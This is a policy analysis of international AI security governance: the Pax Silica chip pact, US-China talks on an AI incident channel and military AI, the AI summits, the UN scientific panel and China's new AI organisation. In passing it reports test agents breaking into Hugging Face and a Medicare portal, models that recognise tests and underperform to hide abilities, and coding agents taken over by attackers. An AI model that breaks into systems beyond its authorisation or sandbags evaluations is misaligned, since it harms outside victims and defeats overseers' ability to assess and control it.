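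Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the most important places in the supply chain, are not signatories. Anews reports that Helberg told the Financial Times he expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. By early December there was no public report that any of them had, and Bureaucracy Times still counted ten signatories on 3 December. They may only have been waiting for approval at home. But it would have been awkward for the Dutch to sign a promise to coordinate while Congress was preparing to override their export policy.

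### China's objection and the American reply

Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded the day after the signing by calling AI a shared asset of humanity and saying there should be no "drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings", according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). When it launched Pax Silica, the State Department had said the group was meant to reduce "coercive dependencies" on suppliers that could use them to apply pressure, not to isolate any one country, VOA reports.

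Members remain free to deal with China. Within days of signing, Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister discussed cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. The text also lets each government decide who the "hostile actors" are. But the rule Washington released the same day applies to Chinese companies by definition, and a member that depends heavily on American chips may find it difficult to disagree with Washington about China for long.

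### Does a secure supply chain make AI safer?

Chip controls can limit the damage from the theft of a frontier model's weights, because a thief with fewer chips can run fewer copies of the model. The controls also make it harder for a hostile government to train such a model itself. They do little to stop smaller groups, which can misuse a model through an ordinary account or run a published one on a modest number of rented chips.

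Chip export controls and the Pax Silica group do not address loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal while an American company was testing them, and no export control applied to the chips the company was using. The San Francisco Declaration covers misuse of sensitive technology but does not mention systems that act against their developers' wishes, so a country could build such a system without breaking any promise in the declaration.

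These measures mostly determine who has advanced AI, but that can also affect how dangerous the technology is. If only a few friendly countries can build frontier models, a safety agreement needs fewer parties, and a secure lead could give those countries time to test their models properly, as Amodei argued in 2023. But the American lead seems to have shrunk despite the controls, judging by the AI Security Institute's cyber tests of open Chinese models. The lead might have been smaller without the controls, and nobody has shown how much the controls contributed to it.

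Export controls also affect what Washington can offer or threaten in a negotiation. It can punish China for breaking a safety agreement by withholding chips, but only if it would otherwise sell them. A complete ban removes that threat, although Washington could offer to relax the ban as a reward. Selling some chips under revocable licences preserves the threat. However, if the Chinese government expects to lose its supply, it will support its own chipmakers, and the threat will weaken as they improve.

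The governments in Pax Silica could do more to prevent the theft of AI models by protecting the data centres where they run. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, and it gave foreign data centres easier access to chips if they met security conditions. The November rule repealed both provisions, days after the United States had promised its partners to protect sensitive technology from theft. Neither had been enforced. The licence requirement would not have stopped thieves, but the security conditions could have made theft harder. The working group on AI security could write similar conditions for data centres in all ten countries. Officials in San Francisco discussed the security of AI models with the president of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, but they have not announced a standard.

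## Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have held official talks on the dangers of AI since May 2024. They have agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also set up a dialogue on AI and promised to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. These are all political commitments. Neither government has agreed to limit its AI development or let the other inspect it.

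Both governments published some of these commitments. Only one side reported the others, and those deserve less trust because an official can describe a friendly remark as an agreement.

### Geneva, Lima and a long gap

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement, but both governments said they had exchanged views on the risks of AI. The Americans said they had also raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Speaking anonymously, American officials had already told reporters that those restrictions were not up for negotiation. The two governments announced no second round of talks before Biden left office in January 2025.

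Biden and Xi achieved more when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments wrote afterwards that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The nuclear promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still misread radar data and report that missiles were on their way, and a president would then base his decision on that mistake. Outsiders cannot check whether the promise is being kept, because both countries keep their nuclear command systems secret. But neither leader has much reason to break it, since that would mean letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The promise is therefore little evidence of whether either government would accept a limit that required it to give something up.

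There is no public record of another official round on AI until Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. The two governments agreed there to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) counted few major new deals of any kind from the summit. The two sides did not trust each other much on AI. The disputes surrounding the visit included a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

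### What the two governments wrote in Washington

In September, economic officials did much of the work on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, focused on the incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the Washington summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these exchanges as part of consultations on trade. Economic officials from the two countries meet often and are used to making deals, but they do not run cyber defence or the armed forces, so other officials would have to carry out much of what they agree.

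Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives the Chinese one.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
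|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |

The texts agree on everything important and differ mainly on the name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The disagreement is harmless, but it shows how one government can present another's politeness as agreement.

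Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi did not say so in public. In his opening remarks, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control".

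The two governments also promised a relationship of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). By that definition, an American policy of staying far ahead in AI would be unfair. Nothing suggests that Trump accepted Wang's definition when he agreed to the word.

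### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries three versions of it from the same interview:

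- people should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

"Any" and "major" lead to different rules. Some warships have guns that can find and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a person, because a sailor might react too slowly. If AI controlled these guns, a rule about any military decision would seem to forbid letting them fire without a person's approval, while a rule about major operations would not. The last version covers only the launch of an operation, so an AI could choose targets once a general had given the order to begin. A 2023 Pentagon directive already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the understanding might change little for American forces if Bessent meant only major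 operations.

No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua does not mention military decisions. A longer Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), reports that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as fields for closer cooperation. The White House had not published its own account when The Straits Times covered the meeting in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

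Bessent may have accurately reported a private agreement, or he may have applied Xi's general remark about human control to the armed forces. Much of the doubt would be settled if a Chinese official said publicly that human control applies to the armed forces, or if this were written into the action plan for "strategic stability" that, by the Chinese account, the leaders ordered at Shenzhen. Even then, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, the governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

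Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that, on the day the two leaders met, Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he added that "we have to watch it".

On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two positions are easier to reconcile if Trump objects mainly to rules that many countries write together. A deal with Xi would leave Trump with a veto, and either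 president could probably drop it without asking anyone else.

### What has happened since

By early December 2026, neither government had published any text on the guardrails, and there was no public report that the incident channel was operating. It was also unclear whether the Dialogue had met as a separate body. The Korea Times suggested in September that the promised November exchange meant the leaders' own meeting. If so, the leaders discussed AI in the same hour as trade, Taiwan and Iran.

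The two militaries have been more active. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), a group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft. China announced in September that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

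### How an incident channel could work

Some commentators have compared the promised channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The line between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, carried typed messages, which gave each side time to translate and think, and left a record. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of nuclear accidents that could start a war. In 1987 they agreed to set up centres in both capitals, staffed day and night, to exchange notices in a fixed format.

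The United States and China have not published a design for AI, and Berkowitz reports that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to say. A channel modelled on the nuclear centres could work like this:

1. **Detection:** a company or agency notices that an AI system has left its test environment or attacked someone else's computers. It tells its own government.
2. **Decision:** officials compare the event with a list of triggers that the two governments have agreed in advance. An attack on a power grid, a hospital or a military network would be on the list.
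3. **First notice:** within a few hours, the national centre sends a short form with the time, the internet addresses that the system is using, the method of attack and the steps under way to stop it.
4. **Checking:** the other centre confirms that it has received the notice, looks for the same addresses in its own records and warns the victims.
5. **Updates:** both centres send new facts at fixed intervals until the system has stopped.

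The first step needs a national law or at least a firm arrangement with companies. In the Medicare break-in, OpenAI had no evident duty to tell even its own government. Chinese officials can more easily demand reports from Chinese companies, but a local manager might still hide an embarrassing accident.

The two governments also need to be able to ask each other questions through the channel, because the victim may notice an attack first. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to realise that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have seen an attack from American computers, and no American official could have explained it during that week. If China had asked about the attack on the first day, the US government would have had a reason to ask every frontier developer to check its tests that day.

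### How the other side could believe a message

A government that deliberately launched a cyberattack could use the channel to blame it on a runaway AI. The other government would then have to decide how much to trust a message of regret.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the problem. American officials see an attack from Chinese servers and put the chance that it is an accident at 30%. They think China would report an accident in 90% of real accidents, but would also claim one in 60% of deliberate attacks. Once the message arrives, the chance of an accident is

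0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39.

The message has raised the estimate by only nine percentage points. Now suppose China also sends the system's activity records and lets American officials watch the attack stop at an agreed minute. They think it would do this in 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, since the records might expose a lie. The chance of an accident becomes

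0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.77.

Evidence therefore persuades only if a liar would find it hard to provide or would lose something by providing it. An early warning can help because a government that alerts the victim before the victim has noticed anything gives up the advantage of surprise, which few deliberate attackers would do. Addresses and times also help because the receiver can check them against its own records without trusting the sender.

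In quiet periods, the centres could exchange weekly test messages and report minor incidents, so that each side learned how quickly and accurately the other replied. Officials would be less afraid to send a prompt notice if the two governments promised not to treat one as an admission of legal liability. These measures would not rule out false messages, and a government already preparing for war would probably ignore a true one.

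### Obstacles to a deeper agreement

Military rivalry makes the Shenzhen understanding harder to keep than the nuclear promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. Requiring a person to approve each decision takes time. Each side would gain if only the other waited for human approval, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and neither can see inside the other's command systems. Liao wants clear rules on which decisions people must make, because commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. He also says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. The two militaries could work on those scenarios together without revealing any equipment.

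Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in December that the United States was not pursuing China's "strangulation" but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Asia-Pacific region. Those aims leave room for talks on accidents, but much less for a limit that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

The chip controls are the most immediate dispute, especially the November rule on foreign data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that rented foreign data centres would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. China's commerce ministry said the new rules broke understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures.

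China has held back so far, and on 24 November it extended its pause in restrictions on exports of gallium and two other minerals to the United States. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said that Beijing was "having some patience" because American agencies follow different practices, but that it had many options. Trump and Xi's wider trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Chinese negotiators could then ask for chips in return for safety measures, an exchange that American officials refused to discuss in 2024.

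Governments also fear revealing what their systems can do. Former American officials whom Chow interviewed think that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which gives Beijing a good reason to say little. Incident reports could also reveal capabilities. If China reported that an AI had breached a well-protected network, American analysts would learn that China had a system capable of it. The agreed form should therefore describe what happened to the victim's computers and leave out how the developer trained the model.

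The two sides do not always mean the same thing by safety. The Chinese word *anquan*, which appears in the Chinese account of Xi's remarks at Shenzhen, covers both safety and security. Chinese rules on generative AI require its output to respect "core socialist values". A Chinese official might regard a chatbot that spreads banned political views as a safety problem, while an American official would call it free speech. The Americans have concentrated on theft and misuse, including misuse by China. Xi's phrase "human control" comes closest to a concern about systems that escape their developers, but he has not said which systems it rules out. A list of triggers could avoid most of this disagreement because each trigger would be an event, such as unauthorised entry into a hospital's computers.

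China has often broken off talks in a crisis, when they would be most useful. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military meetings, including one on unsafe encounters at sea. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva talks, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. From China's point of view, continuing to talk as usual would suggest that it accepted what the United States had done.

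The talks held up better in November 2026, when the group on unsafe encounters met in Shanghai only days after the Commerce Department announced the new chip rules. But a confrontation over Taiwan would strain them far more than a chip dispute. A channel would be more likely to survive such a confrontation if technical staff ran it and both governments promised in advance to keep it open whatever happened elsewhere, though either president could still order his staff to stop answering.

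The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while both were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump has about two years left in office. Xi wants stable relations before a party congress in 2027 and may need them less afterwards.

### Shared interests

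Both governments have said publicly that they share some interests. Xi has named human control and people's well-being. Trump has mostly dismissed the danger, but he promised guardrails because, he said, the technology may be "too super". KJZZ notes that he announced them amid criticism over a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace his cyber director. Bessent argues that keeping a person involved in launching a major operation has "nothing to do with competition".

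His argument is strongest for risks that threaten both countries, such as a faulty system starting a war that neither leader wanted, or terrorists attacking them with AI. Analysts who spoke to ABC News agreed that both countries face such risks, but disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought that because both governments value AI in global competition, it was "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

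Bessent also said in the CNBC interview that American developers had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. An incident channel is compatible with that goal, since sharing warnings would do little to reduce the lead. But a pause would require the United States to give up some of the lead that Bessent thinks protects it.

### What allies are told

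The September agreement includes no announced procedure for informing other countries. Trump met allies in Manila shortly before he travelled to Shenzhen and could have consulted them, but neither he nor they had a published AI proposal to discuss. European governments could also be informed through the US-EU dialogue on China. Shorouk News' *عقد الاجتماع الثامن للحوار الأمريكي الأوروبي حول الصين في بروكسل* reports that American and European Union officials resumed this dialogue in Brussels after a break of more than two years. The State Department's summary of the meeting mentions economic security and foreign policy but not AI. Such meetings can keep allies informed about negotiations, but they are too rare for urgent warnings.

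The channel could therefore leave US allies less informed than China. If an American AI broke into computers in Shanghai and Sydney on the same day, the US government would have promised to warn China, while Australia would depend on a voluntary warning through the Five Eyes. China might also send a notice about software that many countries use and ask the US government to keep the notice secret. The channel's rules should let either government forward whatever defenders need, while withholding details that reveal how the sender's system works.

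Agreements between two powers have been extended to other countries before. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to report nuclear accidents, France made a similar agreement with Moscow in 1976 and Britain did so in 1977. American allies could likewise make their own AI arrangements with China, and Australia has already agreed to hold talks with it. If they all used the same reporting triggers and form, a company or government could send one notice to every country affected. The allies would have to accept China's part in choosing the triggers, and some might refuse.

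The nuclear promise would be easier to extend. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, and China and the United States made a similar commitment in 2024. Of the five countries that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, only Russia had made no comparable promise by the end of 2024. Its president, Vladimir Putin, joined Trump and Xi for talks in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three agreed to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

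## The AI summits, the United Nations and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Talks between the United States and China leave out about 190 other countries, most of which rely on AI that they did not build. Since 2023 many of them have discussed AI at a series of summits and at separate conferences on its military use. In July 2026 the United Nations opened a dialogue to all its members, and China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. None of these forums has given anyone the power to limit or inspect a frontier model. Their main results are a shared scientific account of the dangers and the network of testing institutes, which grew out of the first two summits.

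### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak held the first AI summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Three more have followed:

| Summit | Who backed the main text | Main promise on security | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Identify the dangers of frontier AI together | Signed | Signed |
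| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Work out thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Make AI safe and secure, among many other aims | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Share tools for secure AI voluntarily | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley Park, the signatories warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They promised to study the dangers together but left each government to choose its own policy. On the second day, ten countries and the EU, but not China, met leading AI companies. They agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release.

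Ministers in Seoul were more specific and wanted to define the point at which a model becomes too dangerous without further safeguards. Their examples included a model that could help a terrorist group make biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, promised to set their own risk thresholds and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. No other summit has come as close to a limit on frontier development. But two years later, the United Nations panel found that developers still set these thresholds themselves and that nobody outside the companies verified them.

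The ministers had planned to have proposals for common thresholds ready for Paris, but the governments there adopted none. Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States refused to sign the final statement. A year later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) described Vance's aim as moving the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Britain did not sign either, but its objection was that the statement contained too little about national security.

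In New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Kratsios told delegates that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States still backed the summit's declaration the next day. This was consistent with his position, because the declaration created no bureaucracy and relied on voluntary, industry-led measures. India had also worked to make the declaration widely acceptable. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he was "just trying to maximize the number" of countries behind it, according to Common Dreams.

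The governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned a regular scientific review, which has lasted better than their interest in thresholds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser. Participants in a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said the review's risk categories now appear in Chinese AI law. The remarks are anonymous, so outsiders would have to compare the texts to confirm them. If the participants are right, the summits have influenced Chinese rules without a treaty. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

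### The declarations on military AI

In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By the end of 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, but not China or Russia. The endorsing countries promised to review the legality of AI weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems for a defined purpose, and be able to switch them off. These promises resemble NATO's principles. No outside body checks whether countries keep them, although officials from the endorsing countries met in Maryland in March 2024 to compare their practices.

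The first American draft of the declaration also called for human control over nuclear weapons. The State Department removed that passage before publishing the final version in November 2023, so the many endorsers did not have to take a position on it.

The conference in The Hague was itself the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a research school in Singapore, compares the support for each summit's text in its first weeks. Support has since grown a little for the latest one:

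| Summit | Countries that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

China rejected the Seoul text mainly because of its wording on nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. The text called for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and over every action critical to informing that decision, so it would have covered an AI system that interprets radar data. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted Biden's narrower promise, which covered only the decision.

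In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the joint declaration on military use of AI on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list in *A Coruña Declaration*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 countries, including three with nuclear weapons (Britain, France and Pakistan). RSIS attributes the loss of momentum partly to worse US relations with China, and with Europe after the dispute over Greenland.

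*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) has more practical advice than its predecessors. It says armed forces should keep records that let investigators trace what an AI system did, and train staff on a system before they use it in operations. It also says governments could exchange visits and set up lines for crisis communication. It warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, and names superintelligence as a possible case. But most of the advice on cooperation includes qualifiers that let governments opt out, such as "where feasible and consistent with national security".

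An expert commission that advised the summits had asked for a permanent forum, a central network of experts and a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS notes that the text contains none of these. It also reports that every nuclear-armed country voted against a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained, including the United States, Britain and France, which had already promised human control on their own terms. These three seem to object more to other countries setting the terms than to the promise itself.

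### A scientific panel that makes no recommendations

On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted without a vote a single resolution creating the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution limits both to non-military matters, so neither can take up the use of AI in nuclear command or the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen.

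The secretary-general chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The United States and China, which together hold about 90% of the computing power in the panel's figures, have two members each.

Several of its findings bear directly on whether governments could enforce a security agreement:

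- Attackers have taken over widely used coding agents in up to 84% of documented attempts.
- Some AI models can recognise a test, and a model could do worse on purpose to hide a dangerous ability.
- Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to give them.
- AI is lowering the level of expertise that someone needs to make a biological weapon, but the panel could not say how large the danger is.

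The last finding is more cautious than Amodei's 2023 forecast to the Senate. The panel listed the subject as one on which it could not draw confident conclusions, even though it had three more years of research and did not have to predict when a model would be able to do every step.

The panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence, according to Tanner and colleagues. This makes it easier for American, Chinese and Russian scientists to sign the same report, and gives governments that dislike the findings less reason to dismiss them as an attempt to regulate. But the panel warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Governments with few experts of their own have to decide what to do about this risk without the panel's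 advice.

In practice the panel came close to making recommendations. It wrote that new national and regional AI safety institutes may help countries that lack expertise, and it called a forum at the United Nations "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists.

### Washington in Geneva

The American government opposed the Dialogue before it met. It spoke against this kind of global governance at a Security Council debate the day before the United Nations launched the Dialogue in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the members of the UN's AI panel and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting alongside it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American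 delegate, who called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

Her objection better fits a body with power over companies. The panel summarises research and the Dialogue is a meeting where governments compare their policies, so neither can regulate anything. The American worry makes more sense if it is about what might follow, since a body that starts by collecting evidence can later take on a larger role.

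The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 of the 193 member states, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. Notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) show that she stressed the benefits of wide and responsible adoption. An adviser usually cannot change policy during a meeting, so other delegations had little chance of winning an American commitment.

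Security was part of one of the four main sessions but did not feature in the outcome. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four points on which the co-chairs said delegations were converging: the promise of AI for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of them mentions stolen models, cyberattacks or loss of control.

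South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the next Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The General Assembly has not yet authorised any meeting after that.

### Why governments put capacity-building first

Before Geneva, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping a country get the skills, computers and institutions to use AI and govern it. The ranking covers only those who chose to write, and a government that put safety second may still care about it a great deal.

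The difference matters because governments decide what the United Nations does, while companies, researchers and charities can only advise them. Each government counts equally, and most have no frontier developer to restrain. A minister whose country has few data centres may reasonably see a lack of AI as more urgent than AI security. That minister has little reason to spend time on security negotiations that offer only new duties.

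Some kinds of capacity-building also improve security. Even Australia's well-resourced government left OpenAI's warning about the Medicare break-in unread for almost 36 hours, and a country without a cybersecurity agency might have no one to receive such a warning. Rich countries could pay for round-the-clock contact points, and for local testers who can check whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili or Telugu. Other projects, such as a new data centre with poor security, could add to the danger.

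The ranking also suits China. In the General Assembly debate, its delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The United States offers to sell or lend the technology. According to the Atlantic Council, a programme that Kratsios presented in New Delhi includes loans for buyers, a place for foreign companies in American-led AI projects, and Peace Corps volunteers to help governments use AI in public services. The two countries are therefore competing for the same governments, and in these forums neither has made its help conditional on security measures.

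### China's new organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He warned of an AI "monopoly" and promised every country a say, whatever its wealth, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). The United States and its main allies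 have not joined.

The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI among the organisation's objectives. Neither account describes any power to inspect a developer, limit a model or punish a member.

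The treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization is a stronger legal commitment than the political one signed by Pax Silica's members. But a treaty can create an office and a secretariat without restricting anyone's AI. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China has helped other countries more by publishing its models.

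The organisation's budget, voting rule and first work programme would show whether it will do more. For AI security, the most useful sign would be a requirement that members, including China, report incidents to one another.

### What each side says about the other's groups

The two governments accuse each other of using international groups to gain control of AI:

| | China's objection to American groups | The American objection to global bodies |
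|---|---|---|
| Membership | They exclude countries and divide the world into blocs | They give rivals such as China and Russia a say in the rules |
| Effect on technology | They keep other countries dependent on a few American firms | They slow innovation through bureaucracy |
| Suspected motive | To preserve American dominance | To spread Chinese influence |

Each objection is partly right. China's complaint about exclusion has some basis in the American chip rules. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* says Beijing regards these rules as an attempt to keep "technological hegemony". The licence requirements of November 2026 cover Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members of the Chinese organisation. But they also cover Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, so they are not simply a punishment for China's partners.

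American officials fear that adversaries will shape global standards, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and hosts, gives them some grounds for that fear. But the fear is a less convincing reason to send junior officials to Geneva, because China gains influence there when American ministers stay at home. In Shenzhen, Trump went further than his officials and opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, whoever writes it.

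A country can take part in both blocs. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the Chinese agreement three weeks later, and its government evidently expects to gain from both. A country in that position could pass warnings or testing methods between the two groups, provided neither forces it to choose.

### Do more members mean weaker promises?

Diplomats often assume that a forum must choose between many members and strong commitments, because everyone has to accept the text and each new member can demand that something be removed. The summits partly support this idea. At Bletchley Park, China joined the broad declaration, but the practical agreement on testing came from a smaller meeting without China. The New Delhi declaration had about three times as many supporters as the Seoul ministers' statement but, unlike that statement, had no plan for thresholds. In the military series,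 China did not support the Seoul text because of its wording on nuclear weapons, which was the strongest in the series.

Other cases fit this pattern less well. The A Coruña text lost supporters although it was voluntary and full of exceptions. The United States did not endorse it, but the change of government in Washington explains that at least as well as the wording does, since the Biden administration had endorsed a stronger passage on nuclear weapons two years earlier. The United States also refused to sign the Paris statement, although it was weak on security.

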